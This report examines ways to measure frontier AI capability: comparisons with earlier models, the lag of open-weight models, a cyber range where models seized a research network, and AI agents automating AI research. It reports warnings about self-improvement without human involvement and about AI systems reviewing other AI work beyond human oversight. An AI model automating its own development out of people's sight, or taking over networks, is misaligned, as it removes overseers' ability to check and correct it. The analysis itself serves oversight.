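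The institute has published no such score for its question sets. The nearest evidence comes from SecureBio, whose biologists had the impression that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but that people were still needed because the model's judgement and perspective were limited. This suggests the first of the three outcomes, at least for open-ended work, but it is the view of a few people who had no score to check it against.

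These alternatives take more resources than an ordinary expert baseline, which lasts for as long as the questions are in use. A baseline of experts using a model goes out of date when the next model appears. A group of experts given a week would need to be recruited only once, but few specialists can spare the time, and the group's score would depend on how well its members work together.

### Earlier models

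Comparing a new model with older ones avoids recruiting people at all. Both can take the same test, under the same conditions, on the same day. Zero Energy gave a very clear result of this kind, since two newer OpenAI models solved it and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. SecureBio's knowledge tests show smaller steps:

| SecureBio test | GPT-5.5, before release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.0% | about 54% |
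| Molecular biology | 56.2% | about 60% |
| Rare biological knowledge | 53.2% | 68% |

The two models are almost indistinguishable when compared with the experts, but GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly better than the other model at two subjects and considerably better at the third. On the fourth test, about human pathogens, it did not beat the best earlier score.

Its gain over GPT-5.5 on rare knowledge depends on which GPT-5.5 score one uses. The table implies a gain of about 15 points, with GPT-5.5 at 53.2%, but SecureBio put the gain at about nine, which would mean that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. Refusals can't explain all of the difference, because GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% of the test, and leaving those questions out would raise its score to 56% at most. The 53.2% belongs to a pre-release version, so the released model may have been better, or SecureBio may have used different software around it. This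 problem can arise whenever one compares scores from successive reports. The remedy is to run the old model again, which is possible only while its developer keeps it available.

Comparisons between models also don't show how capable a model is in absolute terms. A model that doubles its predecessor's score may still be too weak to matter, or the predecessor may already have been capable enough to worry about. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro left readers with this uncertainty. An evaluator who has both kinds of comparison can use experts to establish the level once, then use earlier models to track change.

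### Months behind the leading models

Another measure is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match the best closed ones. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

The lag between closed and open-weight models may be more useful to a government than any comparison with people, because it estimates how much time the safeguards on a closed model provide. If the same lag held for Zero Energy, an open-weight model would be able to solve that range within about seven months of GPT-6 Astra's release.

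The lag in months is a poor measure of the difference in ability between open and closed models, though. If a closed model can do ten-hour cyber tasks and time horizons double every eight months, an open model five months behind can do tasks of about 6.5 hours. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, it can do tasks of only about 4.8 hours. So if progress speeds up while the lag shrinks, the gap in ability may stay as wide as before.

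The lag is also known only for past closed models, because nobody can tell how far the open models are behind the newest one until one of them catches up. The figures are also only for cyber. An open-weight developer that trains heavily on code may be four months behind in hacking and much further behind in virology, and the Trends Report's estimate of four to eight months doesn't show whether the lag differs in this way.

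### Harder tests with a plain outcome

Some tests need no human score because their results are clear without one. For example, a model either gains control of the research network in Zero Energy or fails to, and most officials can see why success would matter.

Such tests can stop being useful sooner than a baseline does. Two models solved the Zero Energy range the first time the institute used it, so the range now separates them only by speed and cost. According to Enikos' *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek news report, the quickest run used about $50 of computing. The institute plans to try other companies' models, and the range may still distinguish between those.

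How the models passed may be more informative than the fact that they passed. According to Enikos, they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI had not seen such original security research from a model before, and that it regards its results as a lower bound on the two models' abilities. An expert reading the records can notice such work, but it is hard to quantify, and another expert might be less impressed.

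Clear outcomes are harder to find in biology, where success usually means working with living material. One SecureBio test runs entirely on a computer. It gives a model the paper describing a published biological AI tool and asks the model to rebuild the tool. The result is compared with the original tool's published performance, so nobody needs to recruit or time experts. GPT-5.6 Sol's versions averaged 82% of the published performance, matching or slightly exceeding those of every other model tested.

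The comparison favours the model in one respect, since the scientists had to invent the tool and the model only had to follow their description. It also measures only the finished product, not the time or money either side spent. But it can measure progress further than a question set can, because a model could beat the original and earn a meaningful score above 100%.

### People who use the models

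An uplift study compares people with people, so it doesn't become obsolete when models pass the experts.

Large trials can't keep up with new models, so an evaluator could run one now and then and use quick tests in between to judge whether a new model differs enough to justify another. This only works if the quick tests predict the trials' results, and Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether they do for laboratory work.

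The comparison group is also becoming harder to define. Search engines increasingly answer questions with AI, so researchers running an "internet only" group must either block those answers, which makes the condition artificial, or accept a realistic condition in which both groups have a model. Active Site blocked them, which isolates the models' effect, but fewer and fewer people will search without AI answers.

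### Effects on research

AISI has also begun to describe how models affect the pace of research. In the Trends Report, it judged that AI might shorten the design of plasmids, small circles of DNA used in genetic engineering, from weeks to days. It expected AI agents to speed up research more generally and to make some tasks possible for people without specialist knowledge.

Time saved compares models with people and can keep rising after models pass the experts. If a model cuts a job from three weeks to three days, a better one can cut it to three hours. But AISI gives no timings of people to support its figure of "weeks", and in the same passage it reports that models struggled to design a whole plasmid. The saving is therefore probably what a specialist would gain by handing the searching to a model and finishing the design herself. To measure it, the institute would have to assign real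 projects at random to people with and without a model, and check that the faster designs were as good as the slower ones.

The institute's most prominent use of such a yardstick concerns AI research. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which Downing Street published on 30 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying that self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".

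The letter compares AI with people by the amount of work done rather than by test scores. The business news site Inc. Russia reports that each OpenAI researcher directs AI agents whose daily work equals almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of Anthropic's research work involved AI substantially, but the company had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model fully autonomously.

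"Six working days" could count either the agents' running time or the time people would have needed for the same work. Six eight-hour days are 48 hours, the combined running time of two agents over 24 hours, so the first reading describes a fairly modest set-up. On the second, each researcher has the equivalent of six more colleagues. Inc. Russia's wording fits either reading. The figure probably comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November that covers the company's use of agents and compares it with the cost of human labour.

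Even on the second reading, six days of agent work may not be worth six days of a researcher's work. Some of it will be experiments that nobody would have bothered to run by hand, and some will be wrong. People also have to check it. According to Inc. Russia, the letter itself warns that if agents write more code and run more experiments than people can review, companies will have to hand the reviewing to other AI systems, and errors that slip through could affect the next generation of models.

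The cost figures are a little easier to interpret. In September, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, its agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding share awards. If that figure and the six days describe the same period, a day of agent work costs about a third of a researcher's daily pay. OpenAI evidently thinks the work is worth having, but a company that sells AI has its own reasons to use a lot of it, and its real costs are presumably below its list prices.

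De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from the developers' own assessments, and that they don't know when or by how much progress will accelerate. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. None of the figures comes from a test the institute ran, so this measure depends on the companies' honesty and on how each one counts a task or a day.

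Secrecy also limits the other comparisons. According to the letter, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. The open-weight lag is measured from release dates, so it understates how far the public is behind the most capable models, and a model can be in use for months before it is compared with experts. The institute planned to propose voluntary industry standards within weeks, including some on the transparency of automated research. It would be useful for them to include a shared definition of a day of agent work, because without one OpenAI's six days and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared directly.
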